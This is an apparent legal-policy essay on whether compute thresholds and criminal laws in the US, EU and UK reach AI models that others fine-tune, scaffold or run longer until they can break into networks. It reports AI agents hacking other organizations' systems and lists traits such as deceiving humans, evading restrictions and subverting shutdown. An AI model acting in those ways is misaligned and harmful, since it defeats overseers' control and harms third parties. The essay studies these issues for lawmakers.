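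Ord suggests a way to keep basing the rule on the model itself. It could cover every model above 10^26 FLOP of pre-training, plus models above a lower figure, such as 10^24, whose post-training has taught them to make good use of long reasoning. He concedes this would be more complicated and leave fewer bright lines. It would also fail to cover the trainer's model in the example, because the base model used only 5×10^23 FLOP.

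### Adding later training to the count

The simplest repair is to count fine-tuning. Counting all of it would be impractical, because at the end of 2024 the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than a million models, including over 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama. Lawmakers therefore need a minimum, and the texts set it in different ways.

MIRI has proposed a treaty with fixed compute thresholds. It would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP and any post-training run above 10^23. Runs above 10^22 would need a report to an international body and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors before they began. The treaty would bind states, which would have to forbid violations within their own borders. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares the thresholds in eight proposals for international AI agreements, and MIRI's is the only one with a strict cap on post-training.

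The separate cap is mainly for models that already exist. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. The weights of many of these models are public, so a treaty cannot stop people from running them, but it might stop large modifications. The draft therefore treats all further training of a model that predates the treaty as post-training.

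In the example, the trainer uses half of the general cap and the modifier, at 5×10^22 FLOP, uses half of the post-training cap. Neither breaks a prohibition, though both would need prior approval. Inspectors could therefore refuse the modifier, but only if they learn of the run. The draft lets people keep clusters of up to 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities, and Scher and colleagues calculate that such a cluster needs about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP. The modifier could finish in about five weeks without using a monitored chip. A smaller run would need no approval. The fine-tuning that nearly doubled s1's score on a mathematics exam used at most 2.5×10^19 FLOP, or 1/400 of the amount that triggers a report.

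The European Commission uses a relative test. Its 2025 guidelines on the AI Act treat a modifier as the provider of a new general-purpose model, with a provider's duties, if the modification used more than one third of the original model's training compute. The modifier in the example used 10%, so it does not take on the trainer's legal role. The guidelines are interpretive, and the duties are administrative. A relative test has the advantage that its threshold rises with the original model's compute, whereas a fixed cap of 10^23 would be a fifth of the compute used to train this base model and a thousandth of that used to train a 10^26 model. But neither test measures what the modifier taught the model to do.

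Pistillo and Villalobos would set the minimum lower, at 15% of the original compute, "in one instance or in the aggregate". They round up from 14.4%, their scaling-law estimate of the extra compute needed for a measurable general gain. If loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15, cutting loss by 2% takes 0.98^(−1/0.15), or 1.144, times the original compute. The test is reasonable for general gains, but not for the narrow ones that matter to an offense defined by capability. The modifier's 10% would not count under this rule either.

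California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026, and requires safety frameworks, disclosures and incident reports, with civil penalties, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The text on Counsel Stack, a legal database, defines a "frontier model" as a broadly trained, general model whose training used more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A single company therefore cannot avoid the threshold by training in stages, but the count does not include inference compute.

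The statute is less clear about modifications by outsiders. A developer must publish a new transparency report when it releases a substantially modified version of a frontier model. Out of Control's *More on SB 53* asks whether the original developer must publish one when an unaffiliated party made the changes, and points out that the developer may not know about the changes or be able to find out who made them.

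SB 1047 tried to settle such questions by separating modified models that counted as new "covered models" from those that counted as "derivatives". A California Assembly committee analysis describes a version of the bill in which a covered model was one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, or one made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3×10^25 more operations. The final bill treated a covered model fine-tuned with less compute than that as a derivative, and the developer of the original model also had to take reasonable care over the dangers of derivatives. The blogger thezvi's *SB 1047 Is Weakened* reproduces an earlier amendment under which a model stopped being a derivative once fine-tuning exceeded 25% of the original compute.

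Pistillo and Villalobos also quote an abandoned draft from May 2024 that came closer to a capability test. It would have covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. This would have accounted for better training methods, but developers would have had to predict test scores to know whether the law applied, which would have removed the main advantage of a compute threshold. The draft could also have missed a model that matched the 2024 frontier at breaking into networks but was well behind it on general benchmarks.

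### Six modifiers in a row

Now suppose that six modifiers work on the trainer's base model, each starting from the previous version and using 9×10^22 FLOP. Together they use 5.4×10^23 FLOP, which brings the total to 1.04×10^24, above MIRI's general cap. More than half of that total came from post-training, yet each modifier stayed below 10^23. The first used 18% of the compute already in the model and the sixth used 9.5%, so each was also well below one third.

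| Rule | Status | Does it add up runs by different people? | Result for the six modifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft treaty | Proposed, binds states | No provision for it in the training limits | No cap broken, but each run needs approval |
| AI Act, 10^25 threshold | In force, administrative | Arguably, for work before deployment | The total is about a tenth of the threshold |
| European Commission's one-third test | Guidelines, administrative | No, it looks at each modification | No modifier becomes a provider |
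| SB 53 | In force, civil | Probably not | The total is about a hundredth of the threshold |
| SB 1047 | Vetoed, civil | No clear rule | The base model was never covered |

The treaty's caps apply to a "training run", which it defines as any computational process that optimizes a model's parameters. Neither the definitions nor the article on training counts successive runs together, even when the same person carries them out. The omission is odd, because the article on chips bars owners from the equivalent trick of splitting up a large cluster, or moving chips between sites, to avoid monitoring. Inspectors who approved the first five runs might well refuse the sixth. But 60 modifiers using 9×10^21 FLOP each would reach the same total, and none of them would have to report anything.

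The example is too small to reach the thresholds in SB 53 and the AI Act. If every figure were 100 times larger, the trainer would use 5×10^25 operations and each of the six modifiers 9×10^24, for a total of 1.04×10^26, just above California's threshold. On a narrow reading of SB 53, the last modifier counts only the original run and its own work, or 5.9×10^25 operations, so the result is not a frontier model. On a broader reading, everyone's work counts and the result is a frontier model. But the duties fall on a "frontier developer", which the statute defines as a person who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power to train the model. None of the seven has used that much, so California could have a frontier model with no frontier developer to bear the duties.

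The AI Act leads to a similar result in a different way. Its threshold refers to the compute used to train a model without specifying whose, so it is the text that can most plausibly be read as adding together compute from unrelated developers. But Recital 111 stops the count at deployment, and it is unclear whether modifying a released model triggers a new count. If it does, a chain at ten times the original scale would produce a model of 1.04×10^25 FLOP, which the Act presumes to pose systemic risk. Even then, the one-third test alone would not make any of the six modifiers its provider.

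The 25% amendment to SB 1047 could have left no one with the trainer's duties for a modified model. If the base model had been large enough for the bill to cover, and fine-tuning by different people had counted together, the first two modifiers' fine-tuning would have reached 36% of the original compute. The model would then have stopped being a derivative of the trainer's, but neither modifier would necessarily have done enough to take over the trainer's duties.

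Lawmakers could close the gap by requiring each modifier to publish a running total of training compute with the model's weights. Whoever took the total past the threshold would be responsible. In the original example, that would be the sixth modifier, who contributed less than 9% of the compute. This is workable for a duty to report, since the last person in the chain is easy to identify. As a rule about guilt, it looks arbitrary, and it would fail whenever someone earlier in the chain had published a false total or none.

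### Counting inference

If a threshold is to cover inference, the law needs an exchange rate between running a model and training it. Ord's rule of thumb can be written as

C_eff = C × k^0.7,

where C is the training compute, k is the multiple of normal inference, and C_eff is the training compute that would have had the same effect. The trainer and the modifier together used 5.5×10^23 FLOP. If a single try counts as normal, the deployer's ten tries multiply that by about 5, to 2.8×10^24. This is above MIRI's cap of 10^24, but the deployer would need about 63 tries to reach 10^25 and some 1,700 to reach 10^26.

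Ord offers the formula for rough estimates and warns against relying on it too much. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators convert excess inference compute into equivalent training compute. On their figures, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP normally uses about 10^11 FLOP of inference. If a developer uses 10^14, the 1,000-fold increase has about the same effect as 100 times the training compute, so regulators would treat the model as if it had been trained with 10^26 FLOP.

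It is hard to decide what "normal" means. Pistillo and Villalobos define inference compute as the amount used for one request, but their figure of 10^11 FLOP is close to the compute needed for a single token. An efficient training run uses about 20 tokens per weight, so training a model with N weights takes roughly 6 × N × 20N, or 120N², FLOP. A 10^24 FLOP run would therefore produce a model with about 91 billion weights, which uses about 1.8×10^11 FLOP per token. An ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens would use more than 1,000 times the baseline. Taken literally, the rule would put the model over the American threshold the first time anyone asked it for a page of text.

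A better baseline would be only a partial fix, because the amount of training compute that a given amount of inference compute can replace differs between tasks and models. The trainer would also lose the certainty that makes compute attractive as a measure, since someone else could push the model over the threshold long after release by using more compute to run it.

Other proposals limit the speed of computation, which in principle could cover inference as well as training. *How to Catch a GPU* lists two with strict caps, at 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP per second. The deployer's ten tries use 1.4×10^16 FLOP in total. Even if the deployer ran them all in one second, its speed would be about 1/700 of the lower cap.

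Regulators could instead monitor inference through the companies that sell it. Ansari reviewed twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of models, and found that fifteen use technology already in commercial production. But those ratings assume a cooperative provider, and many of the methods are less effective when people run downloaded weights on their own machines, as the deployer in the example does. Scher and colleagues expect controls on inference to be more invasive than controls on training, which is one reason they want to stop training before dangerous models exist.

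### Rules for firms

A law can also attach duties to a company instead of a model, as SB 53 does in part. Its heavier duties apply to a "large frontier developer", meaning a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A company must meet the compute threshold to be a frontier developer at all, so the revenue test only narrows the group that the threshold has already selected.

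A purer version would cover any company that spends more than a certain sum on AI research, and would apply to everything the company trains, modifies or runs. It would cover an ability whether it came from pre-training, fine-tuning, scaffolding or inference, as long as one company was responsible for all of them. Such a rule could also treat a corporate group as one developer. SB 53 adds up the revenue of affiliates, but its definition of a frontier developer has no similar provision for their compute, which might tempt a company to divide a training run among subsidiaries.

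A firm-based rule does little about strangers, and none of the parties in the example needs to be large. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 16 H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025 and could train the base model in a year. The California Legislature accepted in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and may require further legislation.

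In criminal law, a company's size can help decide who owes a duty, and a statute can punish the breach of that duty, but the company's size can't show who gave a model a forbidden ability.

### A first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds know about most of these gaps, but reply that a threshold is only a first filter for selecting a few models for closer examination. Ansari, though critical of existing thresholds, calls them a useful pre-screen. The AI Act works roughly this way. Crossing 10^25 FLOP creates a presumption, but the Commission can also designate a model below that line on other grounds and change the threshold as technology improves.

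This is a good reply for a reporting duty. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold has to do some tests and paperwork. The duty doesn't automatically cover a dangerous model below the threshold, but regulators can still act when they learn what it can do.

If a crime is defined by training compute, no one can correct the threshold's mistakes at a later stage. An offense of training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP would cover the developer of a harmless model above that threshold and miss the developer of a dangerous one below it. Even a court that thinks the threshold is too high can't convict the developer of the dangerous model, because criminal courts are not supposed to extend an offense beyond its wording. The legislature can lower the threshold, but it can't punish people for runs they completed before the change. MIRI's draft would let the head of the treaty's technical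 body lower the caps immediately for up to 30 days in an emergency. That may suit an agreement between states, but a person who faces prison for a training run needs to know the limit before starting it.

The mental element is also a problem, because a trainer knows its own compute but the sixth modifier may not know how much the others used. If the crime required knowledge that the total exceeded 10^24, the modifier would have a defense unless someone had kept an honest count. MIRI's draft contains a presumption that unauthorized development beyond its training limits is aimed at creating superintelligence. Between governments, this avoids an unwinnable dispute about purpose. In a criminal trial, it would relieve the prosecution of proving intent, and a modifier who had merely miscounted would be treated like someone trying to build superintelligence.

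A compute threshold is better suited to a narrower offense, such as training above a stated amount without a license. The number then defines the prohibited conduct, as a speed limit does. Such an offense would not cover the harm that lawmakers fear in the example unless its threshold were low enough to include thousands of ordinary fine-tuning runs. Even then, the deployer would not need a license, because it trained nothing.

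## How do criminal laws and bills describe a forbidden model?

Criminal laws and bills describe a forbidden model by what it can do, by what someone could easily turn it into, or by what its maker built it for. The choice largely determines which party in the example risks prosecution. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a proposal in the U.S. Congress, uses the first description, and its sponsors' summary adds the second. The United Kingdom uses the third in a narrower offense it has enacted, which covers tools for generating child sexual abuse images.

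### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill on September 3, 2026, and introduced it on September 23. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) lists it as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. The bill's temporary pause on advanced AI uses a training-compute threshold of 10^25 operations. Its permanent bans are based on capability, covering "artificial superintelligence" and any system with certain "precursor" characteristics.

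Sanders and Casar, the bill's sponsors, have described superintelligence in two ways. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" the ability to match or outperform people at a wide variety of mental tasks. It also includes systems capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. Their September 23 release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers to AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains". A system that only matched people would meet the first description but not the second.

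The release also omits the words about easy modification, as does the Associated Press report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), published in the Los Angeles Times. The sponsors may still have kept the idea, since press releases leave out detail. But a court would apply only the words that Congress enacted, and the original trainer's guilt could depend on them.

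The precursor ban covers much weaker systems. Reason, which worked from the bill's text, reports that the bill defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. Two are the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development and the capacity to circumvent restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) names three more: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions. The sixth may be the ability to subvert shutdown commands, which the sponsors mentioned when they announced the bill.

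As reported, none of these traits comes with a success rate, a number of tries or a token budget. The base model in the example breaks into the test network on 1% of tries. A prosecutor could argue that it has the capacity to hack because it sometimes succeeds, and the defense could answer that a system that fails 99 times in 100 lacks the capacity in any useful sense. The other traits raise similar problems, since a program that bluffs at poker deceives humans and a coding assistant that edits its own scaffolding arguably modifies its own functions.

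### The forbidden acts

According to Reason, no one could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one precursor trait, and deployment inside a company would count. For superintelligence, Tom's Guide lists the prohibited acts as developing, deploying, acquiring and distributing it. In the example, these prohibitions would apply to different people.

| Act | Who might commit it | Difficulty for the prosecution |
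|---|---|---|
| Develop | Trainer, modifier, perhaps deployer | The first two models fail the test on their own, and the deployer trained nothing |
| Possess | Anyone who keeps a copy | The trainer has only the base model |
| Fund | An investor, or a client who orders the fine-tuning | The money may go to a company and not to a particular system |
| Deploy | Deployer | Few, if its system displays the trait |
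| Acquire | Deployer, by downloading the modified model | What it downloads fails the test until it adds scaffolding and more tries |
| Distribute | Trainer and modifier, by publishing weights | What they publish fails the test at that time |

Unlike the other acts, possession continues after the release, so what the trainer learns later can matter. Suppose the trainer keeps a copy of the base model, and researchers show months later that it had a listed trait all along. The trainer and everyone who had downloaded the model would then have a reason to delete their copies, and a fair possession offense would need to give them time to do so.

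The criminal penalties would apply to reckless as well as intentional violations, so awareness of the risk could be enough. Tom's Guide reports fines and up to 20 years in prison for certain company decisionmakers and for unaffiliated individuals. Reason describes the decisionmakers as policymakers at federally chartered AI companies. On these accounts, the provision would cover a hobbyist who fine-tuned a model at home but might not cover an engineer who ran the same model's training at a large company.

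Companies could lose their authorization to operate and forfeit intellectual property and other assets. The sponsors also propose a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) explains as forced dissolution. According to the sponsors' summary, the penalties would also apply to anyone who attempts to violate or circumvent the bans. This could matter for a company that deliberately split the work so that no single subsidiary built a forbidden system, but less for three strangers who had no such plan.

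### Does "modified" include scaffolding and longer inference?

The sponsors' summary doesn't define "modified", so whether a change counts depends on the word's ordinary meaning and on what has to be modified. Fine-tuning clearly counts, because it changes the weights. Scaffolding very probably counts too, because the summary refers to an AI system and not just a model, and adding tools and memory changes the system even if the weights stay the same.

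A trainer who released only weights could argue that scaffolding creates a new system rather than modifying an old one. That argument would be weaker for a company that already offered its model through a chat interface, because a system would have existed before anyone added scaffolding.

Longer inference is the hardest case. Letting a program run for ten hours doesn't change the program. If the software limits tokens or tries, raising the limit does change a setting, but calling that a modification stretches the word. The prosecution might not have to prove a modification, because it could argue that a system already "exhibits" the capability if it succeeds when allowed 35 tries. The defense would say that a system exhibits only what it shows under normal conditions. American courts resolve a genuine ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favor, so the prosecution could easily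 lose this argument. Congress could settle the question by covering any system that has the capability "when run with reasonably available tools and computing".

The meaning of "easily" is also uncertain. The modifier's fine-tuning would take about five weeks on 16 H100 chips, or roughly 13,400 chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $27,000, which is easy for a company to afford but not for most hobbyists. The modifier also needs suitable training examples and the skill to use them. A statute could define ease by money, time, expertise or some mixture, and could base the standard on either an expert or an ordinary user.

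What counts as easy also changes over time. Once someone publishes good scaffolding, as Land did for his puzzle-solving system, others can download what took an expert months to build. The same weights could then meet the definition even though the trainer has done nothing more to them.

The phrase could remove the trainer's defense that the ability appeared only later. With scaffolding and 35 tries, the base model passes the 50% threshold, and those tries use less than a minute of one H100's peak output. If suitable scaffolding was available on the day of release, the base model was already easy to modify. The prosecution could then charge the trainer before a modifier or deployer did anything, but it would still have to prove that the trainer knew of the risk.

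### Is the wording too vague?

Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the bill mentions recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI, only once and never defines it. The bill relies instead on the precursor list and the words "could lead to". Reason cites a November 2026 estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of an earlier period. METR attributed most of this speedup to the use of AI in research. Reason accepts that people could dispute whether this shows AI "greatly" accelerating research, but points out that the word "automate" has no such qualifier. The sponsors have said that today's AI can automate research to build smarter AI, so Reason claims that the bill would ban AI already in use.

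That objection is mainly about breadth. A law that plainly banned every current frontier model would be very broad but clear. Vagueness is a separate defect, and it can make a criminal law void under the U.S. Constitution. A criminal law must let ordinary people know what it forbids and must not leave police and prosecutors free to decide that for themselves.

In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the part of a sentencing law that covered crimes posing a "serious potential risk" of injury. That part required judges to imagine the ordinary version of a crime and guess how dangerous it was. The Court said that laws are usually acceptable when they instead apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what a defendant actually did.

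"Easily" might survive that comparison, because experts could try to modify the actual model and tell the court how long it took. "Could lead to" is harder to defend, because nobody has built a superintelligence and there is no record of which characteristics lead to one. If the six listed traits are the only precursors, "could lead to" merely explains why Congress chose them, and a developer can ignore the phrase. If they are examples, the phrase could cover better memory, faster chips or almost any other advance in AI.

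Reason criticizes the recklessness standard because it makes more people criminals than a requirement of intent would. But the standard also protects a developer who had no warning that a model might have a forbidden trait, and courts are more willing to accept imprecise wording when the prosecution must prove a guilty state of mind. This protection can favor trainers who avoid testing, because they can more plausibly claim ignorance than those whose thorough testing reveals risks that can make a model's release reckless.

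The sponsors favor broad wording because they argue that a law which waits for a dangerous ability to appear may come too late. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, cites the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all acknowledged that their AI had hacked into other organizations' systems. The OpenAI case involved more than 1,000 agents, and the company took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. Sanders told reporters that the industry doesn't know where AI may go next. If developers can't predict the route to a dangerous system, a statute that names only one route will probably miss others.

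These incidents are good evidence that a company can overlook what its systems can do. They support early testing and rules that cover abilities a model doesn't show by default. They give less support to prison terms based on whether a model's characteristics "could lead to" superintelligence, since a developer who can't predict how superintelligence would arise can't easily tell which characteristics would contribute to it. Congress could keep the broad aim and let the proposed Department of Artificial Intelligence publish specific tests, with criminal penalties only for failing them. The bill already gives the department power to review plans before development and to approve systems before public deployment.

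Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a narrower rule. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that his outline for legislation includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successors. A developer can track a waiting period more reliably than it can identify a precursor. But the rule would only delay the use of a dangerous model, not forbid anyone to build it. Casar responded by renewing his call for a ban.

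The bill's wording may well change. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders intends to revive the bill when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Casar has spoken of a "skinny bill" limited to recursive self-improvement, according to Reason. Such a bill would avoid the disputes over deception and hacking, but it would have to define recursive self-improvement, which the current bill does not do.

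### The United Kingdom's offense

The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime to "make or adapt a thing for use for creating" child sexual abuse images, or for facilitating their creation. It is also a crime to possess, supply or offer to supply a thing made or adapted for that use. A "thing" includes a program, information in electronic form and a service, so the offense can cover weights, scaffolding and a model that users reach only through a website. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

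Parliament enacted this offense in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, but it was not in force when the Act became law. The official text still marked it as prospective on August 25, 2026, along with parallel offenses for Scotland and Northern Ireland. Ministers set the starting date by regulation.

The words "made or adapted for use" make the offense depend on purpose. In a debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), the Home Office minister Lord Hanson described the amendments that settled the wording as minor drafting changes. The phrase has a close precedent in the Prevention of Crime Act 1953, which defines an offensive weapon as an article "made or adapted for use for causing injury to the person", or one that its carrier intends to use that way. Under that Act, a knuckleduster is made for causing injury and a deliberately broken bottle is adapted for it. A kitchen knife can kill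 but is neither made nor adapted for injury, so it is an offensive weapon only if the person carrying it intends to hurt someone with it.

If courts read the new offense in the same way, they would treat a general image model like the kitchen knife. Suppose a trainer releases a model for ordinary illustration and a modifier fine-tunes it to produce abuse images. The fine-tuned version would be an illegal image generator because the modifier adapted it for the forbidden use, but the original would not be, even if the trainer knew that someone might misuse it. The law of complicity would determine whether the trainer could still be guilty of helping the modifier.

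The new offense has no equivalent of the 1953 Act's rule on intended use. Someone who keeps an unmodified general model and plans to make abuse images with it doesn't possess an illegal generator, though other offenses cover the images. Extra inference probably makes no difference either, because running a model more often doesn't adapt it. Scaffolding written to get around a general model's filters for this purpose would count, because the software is itself made to facilitate creating the images.

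A related provision, *Purported intimate image generators*, covers anyone who makes, adapts, supplies or offers to supply a thing "for use as a generator" of fake intimate images. Here the purpose can be the supplier's as well as the maker's, so someone who marketed an unmodified general model for that use could arguably be guilty of supplying it.

For generators of child sexual abuse images, the defenses depend on what the person did. A person charged with possessing, supplying or offering a generator has a defense if they prove that they did not know, and had no cause to suspect, what it was. A person who received one without asking for it has a defense to possession if they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. Neither defense applies to making or adapting a generator, where the prosecution already has to show the purpose. Further defenses cover work to prevent or investigate crime,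 the security services, and the communications regulator Ofcom.

Under the Act, an internet service that stores users' uploads, such as a model-sharing site, does not commit the offense if it did not know that a file was an illegal generator and promptly removes it after finding out. Directors and managers are guilty if their company commits the offense with their consent or connivance. That requires more than the recklessness in the American bill, because a manager can hardly consent to something without being aware of it.

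### The EU prohibition

From December 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act also prohibits AI systems for generating child sexual abuse material. The Act's sanctions are administrative. Fines for prohibited practices can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small firms. Member states set any prison sentences in their own criminal law.

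The AI Act assigns duties by role. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. The Act's prohibitions generally apply both to providers who supply a prohibited system and to deployers who use one. Someone who modifies a model to build a prohibited system and publishes it under their own name is a provider, even if someone else trained the model. A private person who uses the system for personal purposes is not a deployer, so that use is a matter for national criminal law.

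### Purpose or capability?

Suppose now that the offense in the example, taking over a test network, used each of the three descriptions in turn.

| Description of the forbidden thing | Trainer's base model | Modifier's model | Deployer's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| It passes the test as it stands | No | No | Yes |
| Someone could easily modify it to pass | Probably, with scaffolding and 35 tries | Yes, with scaffolding and 9 tries | It already passes |
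| Someone made or adapted it for break-ins | No | Depends on the modifier's aim | Depends on the deployer's aim |

A purpose test makes it easier for people to know whether they are breaking the law. The modifier knows the purpose of the fine-tuning before starting, and later discoveries about the model don't affect whether it was legal. Prosecutors can look for evidence of the purpose in the training examples, private messages and advertisements. They don't need to decide how many tries count or, in the example, show that the modified model reaches 50%.

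But a purpose test misses people who create a dangerous ability while pursuing something else. Someone who modified a model to get a better tool for defending networks would probably be innocent, even if the tool was equally good at attacking them. The problem is greater for the American bill, because hardly anyone builds AI to disempower humanity, and companies automate AI research to make better products. If the bill punished only those who intended a catastrophe, it would cover almost none of the work that worries its sponsors.

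A capability test for child sexual abuse images, by contrast, would ban many ordinary tools, because many general image models could probably produce such images after some fine-tuning. The purpose test works fairly well here because almost nobody has a legitimate reason to build a generator of abuse images. It is harder to apply to network intrusion, since defenders train and test the same skills that attackers use.

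A legislature could require both capability and a guilty state of mind about it, for instance by punishing anyone who releases a model knowing that it passes a published capability test. In the example, such a law would spare the trainer and the modifier, because their models fail the test, and any deployer who never ran the test. It would punish a deployer who saw that the system passed and offered it to others anyway.

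## When is the original trainer guilty of what others make of the model?

The original trainer is guilty of what others make of its model mainly when it meant to help them commit the offense. It may also be guilty if the statute covers models that others can easily modify, or if the people who changed the model didn't know what they were creating. In American law, foreseeing that somebody will misuse the weights is usually not enough, but it can be enough for some offenses in England.

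Suppose three firms each train the base model from the example and release its weights. The first, the incurious trainer, never tests what a modified version could do. The second, the forewarned trainer, fine-tunes a copy, adds scaffolding and allows ten tries. The copy reaches 57%, above the 50% threshold, but the firm publishes the original weights anyway because its customers want an open model. The third, the willing trainer, publishes the weights hoping strangers will build a tool for breaking into networks.

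### The trainer as principal

A principal is a person whose own conduct meets the definition of the crime. The base model was far below the threshold when training ended, so if the crime is developing or releasing a model above the threshold, none of the three trainers is guilty as a principal. This includes the willing trainer, because a bad purpose is not a crime without the prohibited conduct. A charge of attempt would also fit badly, since it normally requires trying to commit the offense oneself, and the willing trainer has left that to others.

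If a statute covered models that others can easily modify, all three trainers would meet the conduct element they now lack, and their guilt would depend on their states of mind. The willing and the forewarned trainer knew what a little more work would produce. The incurious trainer would be reckless only if it was aware of a substantial risk.

That awareness is hard to prove from general knowledge alone. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, point out that the builders of a base model may not know how others will fine-tune it, or for what purpose. But a trainer can't safely assume that an ability it left out will stay out. *Public Safety*, an analysis by NTIA, a U.S. Commerce Department agency, cites Evo, a model of DNA. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, less than a month after Evo's release someone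 had fine-tuned it on the protein shells of viruses that infect humans. A trainer that had read about such a case before releasing a similar model would find it harder to claim surprise.

Prosecutors can also prove knowledge through willful blindness, which Just Security describes as deliberately avoiding facts that would make one's conduct unlawful. A trainer might be willfully blind if it canceled a planned test of modified versions because it feared the result, but not if it never thought of testing them.

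Even good evidence that a trainer was warned may not persuade a jury. After three people died in a fire in a Ford Pinto, Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide, arguing that its executives knew the fuel tank's design was flawed and had put cost savings first. The jury acquitted Ford, even though the flaw was already in the car when the company sold it. A trainer that was warned can also argue that its model became dangerous only after other people had worked on it.

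### Abilities that come to light later

Better elicitation can cast doubt on that defense. Suppose the trainer releases the weights in March, and in September someone publishes scaffolding that lets the unchanged base model pass the test in ten tries. A prosecutor could argue that the model already had the ability in March and that the September result is late evidence of it, much as a new DNA technique can identify who left a bloodstain years earlier. The trainer would answer that the ability belonged to the weights and the scaffolding together, and that the scaffolding did not exist in March.

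The statute's definition has to settle this. If it refers to tools available at the time of release, the September result counts only if someone could have assembled similar scaffolding in March. The missing piece can be ordinary, like the better memory that raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score. If that piece was available on the day of release, the prosecution has a good argument that the model's ability was available then too. The argument is much weaker if the scaffolding depends on an idea nobody had in March.

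If the definition includes tools that people invent later, the trainer's legal position gets worse each year even if the weights and the law stay the same. The U.S. Constitution's ban on retroactive criminal laws would not clearly help the trainer, because the legislature would not have changed the law. The better objection would be that nobody could have known what the statute prohibited when the model was trained.

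The mental element protects most trainers from guilt for abilities discovered later, because a discovery in September doesn't show what the trainer knew in March. A serious test in February that found nothing would be good evidence that the trainer wasn't reckless, even if the test turned out to have missed the ability. An offense based on negligence would give less protection, since a court would compare what the trainer did with what a reasonable trainer would have tried in February.

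Late discovery also affects whether a prosecution is still possible. For most federal crimes in the United States, prosecutors have five years from the offense to bring charges. If the crime is releasing the model, the five years would normally start at the release, so a dangerous ability discovered in the sixth year would be too late to support charges. England has no general time limit for serious crimes, so a trainer there could be prosecuted decades later.

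### When another person's act breaks the chain

If the crime is causing a model to have a dangerous ability, the prosecution can concede that the base model was below the threshold and argue that releasing it caused what followed. The main obstacle to this argument is what other people chose to do with the model after its release.

The leading English case is *R v Kennedy (No 2)*, which the House of Lords decided in 2007. According to e-lawresources' *R v Kennedy*, a summary for law students, Kennedy filled a syringe with heroin and handed it to Bosque, a fellow hostel resident, who injected himself and died. A jury convicted Kennedy of manslaughter, but the Lords quashed the conviction. They held that a supplier is never guilty of manslaughter when a fully informed and responsible adult freely and voluntarily takes the drug and dies.

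The Lords reasoned that the criminal law generally treats informed adults of sound mind as making their own decisions. They quoted the legal scholar Glanville Williams, who wrote that one person's urging may make another's act much more likely but doesn't cause it the way a stove causes a kettle to boil. They also relied on the philosophers of law Hart and Honoré, who held that a later person's "free, deliberate, and informed intervention" normally relieves the first person of criminal responsibility.

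Foreseeability doesn't restore the causal link in such a case. Kennedy knew what Bosque would do with a full syringe, and Bosque would not have died that way without it. Similarly, if a modifier wants an intrusion tool, knows that fine-tuning will produce one and goes ahead, the modifier's choice means that the trainer did not cause the ability, even if the trainer's own tests had predicted it.

The Court of Appeal's decision in *R v. Benjamin Field* (April 2026) extends the point to a trainer that secretly hopes for the result. Field had given strong whisky to Peter Farquhar, a 69-year-old who trusted him, while secretly intending him to die. An earlier appeal court had upheld the murder conviction on the ground that Field's hidden intention changed the nature of what Farquhar was doing. The new court disagreed. Farquhar knew he was drinking whisky and chose to, so on that basis Field had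 not caused his death. The court found the conviction unsafe, partly because of other faults in the judge's directions, and said it would quash it.

The ruling may not be final, because the court said it would certify a point of law of general public importance, which makes an appeal to the UK Supreme Court possible. *Field* and *Kennedy* also concern people who harmed themselves. A modifier who commits a crime against others is a stronger candidate for breaking the chain of causation, since there is someone other than the trainer to punish.

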